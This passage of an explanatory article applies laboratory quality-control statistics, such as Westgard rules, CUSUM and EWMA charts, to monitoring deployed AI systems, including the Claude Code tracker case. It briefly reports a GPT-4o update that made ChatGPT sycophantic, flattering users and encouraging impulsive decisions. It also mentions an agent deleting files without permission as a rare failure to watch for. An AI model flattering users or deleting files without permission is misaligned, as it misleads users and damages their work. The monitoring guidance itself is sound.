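$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 2.8 \text{ percentage points}$$

The three-deviation limits are then 71.5% and 88.5%. The 2-2s rule signals after two days in a row below 74.3%, and 4-1s after four in a row below 77.2%. R-4s needs two scores from the same run, so the team would have to split the items into two equally difficult halves. Even then, the rule suits AI systems poorly because a fault that affects only one session lowers one score without raising the other. Charting the difference between the halves would be more useful.

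If the true pass rate falls from 80% to 76%, the failure rate rises from 20% to 24%, so users get 20% more wrong answers. The 1-3s rule would signal on only about 8% of days, so the team would wait 12 or 13 days on average for an alarm.

Teams often discover late that their benchmark can't detect small changes. Basedash's *Our AI benchmark couldn't detect a 7 point regression* describes testing whether the company's data-analysis agent could switch to a model that cost 70% less. The cheaper model scored 55.9% and the existing one 63.1%. The company then worked out that its benchmark, which it had used for about a year, could reliably detect only differences of roughly 10 points or more.

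### Fixed questions reduce the noise

The formula above is wrong for most canary evaluations, because it treats each day's questions as a fresh random sample. If the same questions come back every day, their differences in difficulty can't move the score. The only remaining noise is the system's own inconsistency on each item. If item *i* has pass probability *p*ᵢ, the variance of the daily score is

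$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)$$

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this part prediction noise and calls the part that comes from the choice of questions data noise. The two add up to the ordinary binomial variance:

$$\frac{\bar p(1-\bar p)}{n} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i (p_i-\bar p)^2$$

Suppose the system always passes 140 of the 200 items, always fails 20 and passes the other 40 half the time. The average is still 80%. Only the 40 marginal items contribute to the first sum, which is 40 × 0.25 = 10. The standard deviation is therefore √10 items out of 200, or 1.6 percentage points instead of 2.8, and the limits narrow to 75.3% and 84.7%.

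Using the wrong limits can prevent the chart from detecting a real decline. If the pass rate on the marginal items falls from 50% to 30%, the overall pass rate falls to 76%. The correct limits then trigger an alarm on about 31% of days. The binomial limits trigger one on fewer than one day in a thousand, because the lower limit is 71.5% and the 140 easy items keep the score well above it.

Data noise matters when the team draws conclusions about its users. The team may be certain that the score fell four points on these 200 items but uncertain how far it fell across all the questions that people ask, since the score on another 200 items might have fallen by more or less.

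A team can also compare two runs item by item. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. The test counts only flips, the items whose result differs between the two runs. Let *b* be the number of items that passed before and fail now, and *c* the number that failed before and pass now. If the system hasn't got worse, each flip is equally likely to go either way, so *b* behaves like the number of heads in *b* + *c* tosses of a fair coin.

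Suppose 14 items change from pass to fail and 4 change from fail to pass, so the score drops from 160 to 150 out of 200. If changes in either direction were equally likely, the chance of 14 or more of the 18 being failures would be about 1.5%, which is fairly strong evidence of a decline. Someone who used the binomial formula to compare only the two percentages, 80% and 75%, would find a drop of about 1.2 standard deviations and probably ignore it.

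Kübler and colleagues tried this test on Meta's Llama models. When they reran the 8-billion-weight model at temperature zero, or changed only the hardware or serving software, between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores flipped, and the test correctly found no decline. With about 20,000 questions, it detected a loss of 0.3 percentage points in the 70-billion-weight model after they reduced the precision of some stored calculations. The number of flips alone would have been misleading, because two compressed versions of the smaller model had almost the same share of flips, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only the one with 9.0% had lost a detectable amount of accuracy.

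The paper also recommends dropping items that are unlikely to flip, because running them takes compute but adds no signal. In ten slightly randomised runs, 5,604 of 12,032 questions never flipped, and the remaining questions included most of the flips that two compressed versions later produced. This is good advice for detecting a general loss of ability, but the earlier comparison of easy and marginal items showed that it makes corrupted output harder to detect.

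### Shared bad days increase it

Both variance formulas assume that the items succeed or fail independently once their difficulty is known, but something may affect many items on the same day. The servers may be busier, the provider may be using a different mix of chips, or a model that serves as the grader may be slightly stricter. This adds a day-to-day variance, τ², to the variance from individual items:

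$$\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) + \tau^2$$

If τ is 1.2 points in the running example, the total standard deviation is √(1.6² + 1.2²), or 2.0 points. A team that set its limits at three times 1.6 points would get a false alarm about once every 60 days instead of once every 370.

Adding more items to a run doesn't reduce τ. If server load causes the variation, a thousand questions sent to an overloaded server at nine in the morning are all affected by the same load, so the team would have to spread its runs over the day.

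The safest method is to calculate the standard deviation from the daily scores during the baseline period, as laboratories do. The formula for fixed items is useful as a check. With 20 baseline days and no shared noise, the observed variance should usually be between about 0.5 and 1.7 times the variance from the formula. A much higher ratio suggests that something varies from day to day, and the team should try to find out what before it accepts the wider limits.

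### Adding up small departures

The 1-3s rule judges each day separately, so it forgets that yesterday was slightly bad too. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, keeps a running total. The British statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954. To detect a fall in the score, the team calculates

$$C_t = \max\left(0,\; C_{t-1} + \frac{\mu - x_t}{\sigma} - k\right)$$

where *x* is today's score, μ the baseline mean and σ the standard deviation. The total starts at zero, and the chart signals when it exceeds a limit *h*. A second total with the sign reversed detects a rise. The allowance *k* makes the total drift back to zero when nothing has changed. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that *k* should be half the shift the team wants to catch, because no other chart with the same average time between false alarms then detects that shift sooner. The usual choice is *k* = 0.5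 and *h* = 5.

With a baseline of 80% and a standard deviation of 2 points, a slightly weakened system might produce these scores:

| Day | Score | SD below baseline | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.0% | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 77.0% | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 78.5% | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 76.5% | 1.75 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 77.5% | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 6 | 77.5% | 1.25 | 4.00 |
| 7 | 79.0% | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 76.5% | 1.75 | 5.25 |

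The CUSUM signals on day 8. None of the Westgard rules has signalled by then, because no score is even two standard deviations below the mean and day 7 interrupts the run of low scores that the 4-1s rule requires.

The average run lengths below show how much the CUSUM improves on the Westgard rules. Those for the Westgard rules are the inverse of Walker and colleagues' alarm rates. The CUSUM's average of 10.38 runs to detect a shift of one standard deviation comes from SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, and its other values are standard for the same settings.

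| Method | No change | Shift of 1 SD | Shift of 2 SD | Shift of 3 SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3s alone | 370 | 44 | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| 1-3s, 2-2s and 4-1s | 217 | 17 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| All five rejection rules | 159 | 13 | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| CUSUM (*k* = 0.5, *h* = 5) | 465 | 10 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a small shift more than four times as fast as the 1-3s rule and raises fewer false alarms. It is slightly slower for a very large shift, so a team should use both. These are averages, and the actual wait varies widely. Walker and colleagues mention that clinical laboratories rarely use CUSUM charts, even though some statisticians prefer them to multiple rules. Technicians once had to do the sums by hand, but an AI team can automate them.

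After a repair, the team can find out sooner whether the fault is gone by starting the running total at half the limit instead of zero. According to SigmaXL, this shortens the average time to detect a one-standard-deviation shift from 10.38 runs to 6.35, with a false alarm about every 430 runs.

The CUSUM is sensitive to errors in the baseline because it adds the same error again with every run. A baseline mean estimated from 20 runs has a standard error of 0.22 standard deviations. If the team overestimates the true mean by that much, which is quite normal, false alarms will occur about every 170 runs instead of every 465. A longer baseline is the best remedy.

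The limits also have to match the normal scatter. According to *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025), the machine-learning literature on detecting drift hardly discusses that scatter. A threshold copied from someone else's software therefore means little until the team relates it to the standard deviation of its own measurements. In the example, *k* corresponds to 1 percentage point and *h* to 10.

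An alternative, the exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart, gives recent scores more weight than old ones and detects small shifts about as quickly. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes both charts as ways to monitor medical AI after its release.

### Many scores, checked every day

A team with 20 charts and two-deviation limits has the same problem as laboratories had with their 20-test analysers in the 1970s. Each chart stays within its limits 95.45% of the time, so if the charts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

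$$1 - 0.9545^{20} \approx 61\%$$

Three-deviation limits reduce this to about 5%, which is still about one false alarm every three weeks. To get only one a year across all 20 charts, the team would need limits at about 3.8 standard deviations, which would miss more real faults. It may be better to choose a few scores that can trigger an investigation and use the rest only to help find the cause.

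Some scores normally rise and fall together, and a change in that relationship can be informative even if each score looks normal. Hotelling's T-squared measures how unusual a whole set of scores is:

$$T^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here **x** is the list of today's scores, **μ** the list of their baseline means and **Σ** the table of their variances and covariances. For example, two sets of coding questions might have scores with a correlation of 0.8. A limit of 11.8 on T² gives the same false alarm rate as limits of three standard deviations on a single score. If both scores are 1.5 standard deviations below their means, T² is 2.5, well within the limit. If one is 1.5 above and the other 1.5 below, T² is 22.5, far beyond the limit, perhaps because the system now handles one programming language better and another worse.

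The method needs a lot of data. For 20 scores the team has to estimate 20 variances and 190 covariances, and with only 20 baseline runs T² can't be calculated because the estimated **Σ** has no inverse. T² also doesn't show which score is responsible for a change. A fault that affects only one score is harder to detect because T² also includes the random variation in the others. With 20 uncorrelated scores, one of them would have to move by nearly five standard deviations before T² would typically cross its limit.

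Kübler and colleagues offer three simpler ways to combine several benchmarks. The first pools all the flips into one test, which works best when every benchmark gets slightly worse. The second takes the benchmark with the most significant drop and calculates how often chance would produce a drop that large on any of them, which works best when only one has changed. The third, Fisher's method, combines the separate p-values and is a compromise between the first two. For one compressed Llama model, the pooled test gave a p-value of 0.21, while the other two gave about 0.013. Running all three and accepting any alarm can raise the false alarm rate to as much as three times the nominal rate.

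Repeated testing causes the same trouble with a single score. A test with a 5% false alarm rate is designed for one look at the data. A team that applies it to new data every day has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in 30 quiet days. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, a discussion article from June of that year, argues that monitoring should use methods designed for continual checking. The team computes a statistic *W* after each new result and stops at the first time it passes a limit *b*:

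$$\tau_{\text{alarm}} = \inf\{t \geq 1 : W_t > b\}$$

A sequential method sets the limit *b* on its statistic to control false alarms over the whole monitoring period. The CUSUM is one such method, with *C* as the statistic and *h* as the limit.

Xie's second argument is that a deployed model's answers aren't a series of independent draws, because they depend on earlier messages, tool results and users' reactions. The argument is strongest for live conversations. Running control items in fresh sessions avoids much of the problem, but a busy week or a gradual software rollout can still make successive days resemble each other. If the correlation between consecutive days is 0.3 and fades geometrically over longer gaps, the variance of a long sum is nearly double what it would be if the days were independent, and a CUSUM with the usual limit will raise too many alarms. To correct for this, a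 team can replay blocks of several consecutive baseline days and raise *h* until false alarms are rare enough. Xie argues for using these methods but presents no experiments, so the article doesn't show how well they work on language models.

### How large a change matters?

Walker and colleagues point out that the formal false alarm rate counts only alarms raised when nothing at all has changed, which applies to every rule above. If a shift of one standard deviation is too small to matter, the five rejection rules together still produce a useless alarm on 7.71% of runs when the mean is off by that much.

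Laboratories handle this by first deciding how much error a doctor can tolerate. They then calculate the sigma metric:

$$\text{sigma} = \frac{\text{allowable error} - |\text{bias}|}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The earlier instrument's control has a mean of 250 and a standard deviation of 5. If the allowable error is 25 and the instrument reads 2 too high, the sigma metric is (25 − 2)/5 = 4.6. Individual patients' results scatter around the mean, so some exceed the allowable error before the mean has moved that far. Laboratories therefore subtract 1.65 from the sigma metric to get the shift that would put 5% of results outside the limit, which here is 2.95 standard deviations.

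Westgard suggests choosing a rule, or combination of rules, that detects the critical shift at least 90% of the time with no more than 5% false rejections. With two controls per run, the 1-3s rule detects a shift of 2.95 standard deviations about 73% of the time, so a laboratory with that critical shift should add rules or controls. The same rule detects the critical shift 99% of the time at a sigma of 6, where it is enough by itself, but only about 45% of the time at a sigma of 4. More precise instruments therefore need simpler rules.

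An AI team can adapt this idea by treating the allowable error as the largest fall in the pass rate it will accept, and the bias as any amount by which the system is already below the standard it met at approval. The deduction of 1.65 no longer applies, because the scatter on the chart comes from testing a limited number of items and users don't experience it.

Suppose the team would accept a fall of 6 points, the system is already 1 point below its approved score, and the standard deviation is 2. The sigma metric is 2.5, so a further fall of 2.5 standard deviations is unacceptable. The 1-3s rule has a 31% chance of catching such a fall on the first day and a 92% chance of catching it within a week. If a week is too long, the team has to reduce the noise. Detecting the fall on the first day 90% of the time would require a standard deviation of less than 1.2 points. Repeating the questions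 wouldn't be enough, because the day-to-day noise alone is roughly that large in this example.

As a rough guide, three-standard-deviation limits are enough when the sigma metric is above about 4. Between 2.5 and 4, they usually detect a change within days, and adding the 2-2s rule helps. Below 2.5, a CUSUM works better, and below 1, the team probably needs a better set of items.

Choosing the allowable error is the hard part, as Anthropic's misjudgement over Claude Code's default effort showed. For many blood tests, a laboratory can look up limits that regulators or professional bodies have set, but an AI team usually has to set its own, preferably before an unwelcome result can influence the choice.

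### Failures too rare to chart

Some failures are so serious that the normal rate should be close to zero, such as an agent deleting files without permission. A chart of these will show zeros day after day, which can give a false sense of security. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

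By the rule of three, a team that sees no failures in 300 runs can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1%. A system that handles 100,000 requests a day could still fail close to 1,000 times a day. To bring the limit down to one in 10,000, the team needs 30,000 runs without a failure.

The 1% limit is too optimistic if the runs aren't independent or don't resemble real use. Running ten items once a day for a month gives 300 runs, but they cover only ten situations. They also measure the average over the month, so they can't rule out a fault that started yesterday. If the grader misses four failures in five, the limit after 300 clean verdicts is about 5%.

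When failures are rare, the team can chart the number of runs between them. If a failure normally occurs once in 1,000 runs, the next one will come within 50 runs only about 5% of the time, so two failures that close together deserve attention. For the most serious failures, a single confirmed case should start an investigation regardless of the statistics.

### MarginLab's tracker of Claude Code

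Users of Claude Code can follow a public chart of this kind. MarginLab, which describes itself as independent of the AI developers, runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-Bench-Pro, a benchmark of programming problems. According to FeedBagel's *Independent Performance Tracker for Claude Code Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench-Pro*, Anthropic's postmortem of September 2025 prompted the project. MarginLab uses the latest release of Claude Code with the newest top model, so its tests cover the scaffolding as well as the model.

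In late January 2026, MarginLab's tracker reported a statistically significant drop in the pass rate, from a baseline of 58% to about 54% over the previous 30 days. Hundreds of programmers discussed the result on Hacker News. Ofir Press, a co-author of the original SWE-bench benchmark, objected that 50 tasks run once a day were too few, and that much of the movement could be chance. He would have used 300 tasks and averaged five or ten runs a day. Five runs would produce 1,500 results a day, as many as MarginLab collected in a month.

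For a daily benchmark of 50 tasks with a baseline pass rate of 58%, the binomial standard deviation is 7 points, so a single day's result has to differ from the baseline by about 14 points to be significant even at the 5% level. One day's results therefore can't distinguish 50% from 58%, the example one commenter asked about.

The monthly figure is harder to dismiss. The graph began on 8 January and the discussion took place on the 29th, so the figure probably rested on at most 22 days, or 1,100 runs. Its standard deviation would be 1.5 points, which makes a 4-point drop 2.7 standard deviations. But this calculation treats the 58% baseline as exact, and another commenter pointed out that MarginLab seemed to do the same. The drop is only 1.9 standard deviations if the baseline also came from 1,100 runs, and 1.3 if it came from a single week. Others asked why the graph started on 8 January,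 since later scores will tend to fall below a baseline taken from an unusually good period.

The calculation can also err in the other direction. MarginLab says it models the tests as Bernoulli trials, meaning coin tosses with the same chance of success. If it runs the same 50 tasks every day, and Claude Code nearly always passes some and nearly always fails others, the true scatter is smaller than the binomial formula gives and the drop is more significant than it looks. Results for each task would settle this, because anyone could then calculate the correct variance or count the tasks that switched between passing and failing.

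Thariq, a member of Anthropic's Claude Code team, then confirmed in the thread that a fault had entered the program's harness on 26 January and that the company had rolled it back on the 28th. These dates don't fit the measured decline well, although some readers took the confirmation as proof that the tracker worked. The fault was present on at most three of the 22 days. To lower the average by 4 points on its own, it would have had to cut the pass rate on those days by about 29 points, far outside even the daily limits. Either the fault caused only a small part of the decline, or much of the apparent decline was chance. One user said the trouble had begun before the 26th, but that is only a personal impression.

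The tracker later displayed the change required for significance at each sample size, which *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* lists as 13.8 points for 50 runs, 4.8 for 350 and 2.3 for 1,400. The binomial formula gives about 13.8, 5.2 and 2.6 before any allowance for error in the baseline, so the limits for longer periods still look slightly too narrow. MarginLab also tests the daily, weekly and monthly figures separately, so random variation can trigger an alarm in any of three tests each day.

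A CUSUM would use the same data more efficiently, but it can't make up for so few tasks. If the daily standard deviation is 7 points, a lasting 4-point drop is less than 0.6 standard deviations, and a CUSUM with the usual settings would take about four weeks on average to signal it. In the four days that the brevity instruction was in place, the tracker would have collected 200 results, whose average has a standard deviation of 3.5 points, enough to hide a 3% drop. The instruction also arrived on the same day as Opus 4.7, so a tracker that always moves to the newest model would have had no earlier baseline.

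## Changes in inputs and users that fixed items cannot detect

Because control items are the same every morning, they can't detect a change in what users send, and more items or a better statistical rule wouldn't help.

Suppose a system correctly answers 95% of easy requests and 60% of hard ones. While 80% of requests are easy, its overall accuracy is

$$0.80 \times 95\% + 0.20 \times 60\% = 88\%$$

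If users start sending easy and hard requests in equal numbers, accuracy falls from 88% to 77.5%, although the system is as good as before at each kind of request. The easy control items still average 95% and the hard ones 60%, so the charts stay flat.

The same arithmetic works for any number of kinds of request. If *w*ₖ is the share of requests of kind *k*, *w*′ₖ the share after the change, and *a*ₖ the system's accuracy on them, then

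$$\Delta Q = \sum_k a_k\,\Delta w_k + \sum_k w'_k\,\Delta a_k$$

The first sum is the effect of the mix and the second is the effect of the system. Control items measure only Δ*a*, the change in accuracy. In the example, the first sum is −10.5 points and the second is zero.

The two effects can also cancel. If the share of easy requests rises from 80% to 90% while accuracy falls to 92% on easy requests and 54% on hard ones, overall accuracy is still about 88%. Live measurements therefore can't replace control items, which could reveal a fault that a team watching only the overall figure would miss.

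Accuracy varies with the kind of request. In a January 2026 report, Anthropic found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Average success will therefore tend to fall if users move to longer tasks.

### How inputs and users change

The mix of requests can change within months. *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026) compared samples of Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 and February 2026. Coursework fell from 19% to 12% of conversations, and personal use rose from 35% to 42%. Anthropic attributes these changes partly to students' winter holidays and partly to an influx of casual users.

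The mix of requests also varies with the calendar. In a June report based on continuous sampling, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use made up about 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A team that charts live answers therefore has to compare Saturdays with Saturdays and expect some days to be unusual.

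Different people may also get different results from the same system. In *Learning curves*, people who had used Claude for at least six months had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users, and 3 to 4 points more often after adjustments for factors such as the task. Claude judged success, and people who got poor results may have stopped using it, so experience may not be the cause. A change in the mix of users would usually have little effect on average success. If experienced users fell from 60% to 40% of the total and succeeded 4 points more often, overall success would drop by 0.8 points.

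Changes in the user population can make other measurements hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long Claude Code works before it stops. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and many people were returning from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work. Anthropic suspects both changes contributed to the decline but can't separate their effects.

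Users can also check answers less over time, which changes the harm an error does without changing any input or output. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions approve every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with 750 sessions. Suppose 5% of an agent's actions are wrong, and users catch 80% of the errors when they approve each action but only 40% when they don't. If automatic approval rises from 20% to 40% of sessions, uncaught errors rise from 1.4% to 1.8% of all actions. The real effect could be smaller, because experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a different style of supervision rather than a lack of it.

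How much users rely on a model and what they ask it about can change together. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The update had changed the weights, so the sycophancy didn't arise in a frozen model. But OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) also reports that users were asking for deeply personal advice more often than they had a year earlier, and that the company hadn't made this use a primary focus of its safety work.

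OpenAI also found that stored memory made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Control items would rarely detect this because a careful team uses a clean account for every run. The team could also keep a few test accounts that accumulate notes as a real user's would, and run the same items on both kinds of account. If the scores diverge over several months, memory is a likely cause. Long conversations need a similar comparison, with the same item asked at the start of a session and after fifty turns.

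Control items that use stored copies of web pages and files are stable, but they cannot detect changes in the live versions. A team can run each item with both the stored and the live version. If the system answers correctly from the stored page but not from the live one, either the page or the tool that fetches it has changed.

Answer keys can also go out of date. If a hospital adopts a new guideline, the grader will keep passing the old advice until somebody updates the key. If the system retrieves the new guideline and answers correctly, the grader will mark the answer wrong, and the team may get a false alarm. Each answer key should therefore have a review date and a named expert.

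Statisticians have names for some of these changes. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer to each input doesn't. In concept drift, the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes, as with the new guideline. In label shift, some outcomes become more common but the cases with each outcome look the same as before, as when more patients have flu in winter. Reliance doesn't fit any of these definitions, because they cover only inputs and correct answers.

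### Do general models decline when their users change?

Hospitals have long assumed that a predictive model will get worse as their patients change. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), about a tool that prioritises scans for radiologists, cites studies indicating that more than 90% of AI models can lose performance over time. It adds that people most often attribute the decline to subtle changes in the input data, such as a new scanner or a different way of processing images.

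Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models require a new form of oversight* that this assumption does not hold for general language models. A sepsis predictor learns from a limited set of patients and always fits them somewhat too closely, so its accuracy is bound to fall on patients who differ from them. A language model wasn't trained for any one clinical task or population, so it has no such close fit to lose. Most clinical tasks probably lie outside its training data from the first day.

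They therefore propose monitoring capabilities, such as summarising or translating, instead of each task separately. They imagine a hospital that uses one model to summarise hospital stays, draft notes from consultations and write discharge instructions. In each task, the model occasionally leaves out information, but too rarely to attract attention. When staff combine the results from all three tasks, they find that the errors occur when the input exceeds a certain length.

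Combining tasks can help detect a small rise in errors that affects all of them. Suppose each of three tasks produces 400 texts a week and 2% normally lack something, so the hospital expects 8 faulty texts per task, with a standard deviation of 2.8. If the rate rises to 3%, each task has 12, which is only 1.4 standard deviations above normal. Together they have 36 instead of 24, which is 2.5 standard deviations above normal. But if all 12 extra errors were in one task, that task's own chart would be 4.3 standard deviations above normal and the combined chart still only 2.5. In Li's simulation, described earlier, a combined monitor missed a decline in one topic. The hospital should keep both kinds of chart, since it can draw them from the same data.

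Teams still need to watch inputs, even though Kellogg and colleagues make a good case against expecting steady decay. In the example at the start of this section, overall accuracy falls although the model doesn't decline, because users begin to send more of the hard requests it always handled worse. This can happen to any model whose accuracy varies between requests. Kellogg and colleagues also expect a language model to behave differently across populations in ways that aren't necessarily predictable. They count outdated knowledge, prompts and the setting in which people use the model among the causes of poor performance. A team can't assume the direction of the change, because a new group of users might send easier requests and raise the average.

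Their article has no data on how well the approach works. It also leaves the alarm thresholds to future work and recommends setting them with methods from statistical quality control.

### Using patients' results as a control

Laboratories can monitor patient samples as well as controls. *A Two-Tier Patient-Based Real-Time Quality Control Program* traces this method to the "average of normals", which Hoffmann and Waid proposed in 1965. One patient's result is weak evidence about the instrument, but the average of many patients' results should stay fairly constant from day to day. If it shifts, the instrument may have a fault. The modern version, patient-based real-time quality control, recalculates an average after every result, so it can detect a fault that starts between two control runs. *Comparison of EWMA, MA, and MQ Under a Unified PBRTQC Framework* identifies the time between runs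 as a gap in routine control.

The simplest version is a moving average of the last *N* results. The exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA), mentioned earlier as an alternative to the CUSUM, gives the newest result a weight λ and reduces the influence of all older ones:

$$\text{EWMA}_t = (1-\lambda)\,\text{EWMA}_{t-1} + \lambda x_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{2}{N+1}$$

Suppose patients' sodium results average 140 with a standard deviation of 3, and the laboratory chooses *N* = 39, which makes λ 0.05. If the results are independent, the standard deviation of the EWMA is 3 × √(λ/(2 − λ)), or about 0.48, and limits three standard deviations from the average are roughly 138.6 and 141.4. If the instrument starts reading 2 too high, the EWMA climbs towards 142 and typically crosses the upper limit after about 25 patients. A smaller λ would allow narrower limits but make the EWMA respond more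 slowly.

A laboratory in Xi'an used such a chart alongside its ordinary controls. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative study on the quality control effectiveness of AI-PBRTQC and traditional PBRTQC*, report that the patient chart for cholesterol raised an alarm on 19 September, three days before the control sample showed a clear error. They attribute the error to a reagent bottle that had been open too long, but they also give 22 September as the day it was opened. If that date is right, the first alarm must have had another cause, so this isn't strong evidence that patient charts detect errors sooner.

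False alarms are the main difficulty, because patient averages can shift when the patients change as well as when the instrument does. Giannoli and colleagues recommend patient averages only for a stable population and advise leaving out departments such as dialysis and intensive care, whose patients aren't representative. They also consider the method unsuitable for some tests, including tumour markers.

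Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Time-of-Day-Associated Variation in Serum CO2 Patient-Result Distribution*, analysed 168,957 serum CO2 results from three instruments at a Beijing hospital. The average was 23.6 millimoles per litre during the peak, between 10:00 and 13:00, and 23.0 at other times of the working day. The mix of patients also differed, with hospital wards sending 29% of the samples during the peak and 76% outside it. The team used a simple moving average of 15 results because an EWMA chart had false alarm rates of 31% and 48% in their first tests. With one set of limits for the whole day, the moving average had a false alarm rate of 0.96% during the peak and 0.06% outside it. Separate limits for the peak reduced its rate to 0.07%.

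The separate limits made detection slower during the peak but faster at other times. When Jiang and colleagues simulated a 12% error, it affected an average of 236 peak-time results before the alarm, compared with 109 under the common limits. Outside the peak, the separate limits reduced the average from 429 to 143. The researchers chose the peak hours from the same data they used to test the limits, so the method may perform less well elsewhere.

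A laboratory can also predict each patient's result and chart only the difference between the predicted and measured values. Su, Zhang and colleagues did this for six tumour markers in *A Comparative Study of the Clinical Laboratory Quality Control Performance of AI-PBRTQC* (2026), using a small neural network that used age, sex, department and diagnosis. With the false alarm rate set at 0.1%, their method reduced the number of patients affected before detection by an average of 62% compared with an EWMA of the raw results. Another method, which first sorted patients into groups, was 23% slower than the plain EWMA. The 62% reduction suggests that Giannoli and colleagues' advice on tumour markers could become outdated if laboratories can adjust for differences between patients well enough.

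In all these studies, the laboratory is looking for faults in the instrument and treats changes in the patients as a nuisance. An AI team needs to know about both, since either can give users worse answers. It can often distinguish them by comparing live measurements with control items:

| Control scores | Quality of live answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Falls | A fault in the deployed system |
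| Steady | Falls | An input shift, or a fault that the control items don't cover |
| Fall | Steady | A fault that affects few users, an outdated answer key, or a false alarm |
| Steady | Steady | No detectable change, or changes that cancel |

### From laboratories to clinical algorithms

*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) proposes that hospitals set up units to monitor clinical algorithms with the same statistical charts. These units would chart the inputs, the outcomes and the relationship between the two, and investigate when a chart crossed its limits. In a simulated example, an algorithm forecasts blood pressure. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes at the 30th patient, and the chart raises an alarm at the 35th. One simulated shift doesn't show how quickly the method would detect changes in a hospital, where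 they may be smaller and the data worse.

The Mayo Clinic has tried something similar with a real model. *Considerations for Quality Control Monitoring of Machine Learning Models in Clinical Practice*, by Faust, Wilson and colleagues, describes two years of monitoring Control Tower, a model that predicts which hospital patients will need palliative care. The model uses 126 features, such as laboratory values and vital signs, and the hospital's software calls it about 80,000 times a day. Four people took turns, a month at a time, checking the monitoring charts every Monday and Thursday. A check took five to ten minutes if nothing was wrong.

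The team had no data on outcomes, so it charted the model's predicted probabilities and compared the last two weeks with the training data. It also charted every feature, the share of missing values and the number of calls per day. Each feature's history appeared in green or red, depending on whether the feature had drifted significantly from the training data. Because some features hardly affect the predictions, the team listed the features by importance to decide which changes to investigate first.

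The feature charts revealed a problem that a fixed control item would probably have missed. The recorded number of troponin tests, which doctors use to detect heart damage, was gradually falling. Doctors were still ordering the test, but the hospital had adopted a new laboratory code for it. The new code wasn't in the training data, so the software didn't recognise the results. A stored patient record with the old code would have produced the same prediction every day. The team fixed the problem by linking the new code to the troponin feature, without retraining the model.

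Most of the other problems were ordinary technical failures, such as databases that went offline during nightly updates. The team used four colours to inform clinicians of the tool's status. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a minor change in layout. Yellow meant clinicians should use their discretion, for instance because scores were a day old, and red meant they should not use the tool.

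Faust and colleagues also planned to monitor concept drift, but that required a separate data pipeline to record which patients received palliative care, and they never built it because other work took priority. They report that the average predicted probability rose by 0.005% a day, which they consider functionally small. Over two years this adds up to about 3.7%. If they mean percentage points, that is a considerable rise for a score that is close to zero for most patients. Without outcomes, the team couldn't tell whether more patients needed palliative care or the predictions had become less accurate.

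### Monitoring a language model's live traffic

Control Tower has 126 named inputs, so its team knew what to chart. Chatbot messages don't come with named fields, so a chatbot's team has to create them. Useful features include the message's length, language and topic, the number of earlier turns, and whether the system read stored memories or web pages. The team can also convert each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure how far the average embedding has moved. *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine* (2026) lists comparisons of embeddings and statistical tests on incoming data among the ways to get early warning of drift.

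These charts take little work because nobody has to grade answers, but they can't show whether a change does any harm. The team can roughly estimate the effect on accuracy by weighting its existing control scores by the new mix of requests. In the example at the start of this section, if the share of hard requests rises from 20% to 30%, the estimated overall accuracy is 84.5%. This method works only if the control items resemble what users send, and the team has no score for an entirely new kind of request.

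The more direct method is to grade a random sample of live answers. With 200 answers a week and accuracy of 88%, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy is 2.3 points. The fall to 77.5% would be unmistakable, but a fall of 3 points would often look like chance. Because the questions are new each week, the team loses the lower noise of fixed items. If it grades 100 easy and 100 hard requests and weights the results by their shares of traffic, the standard deviation drops only to 2.0 points. More usefully, the team gets separate accuracy figures for easy and hard requests, which it can use to tell whether the system or the mix of requests has changed.

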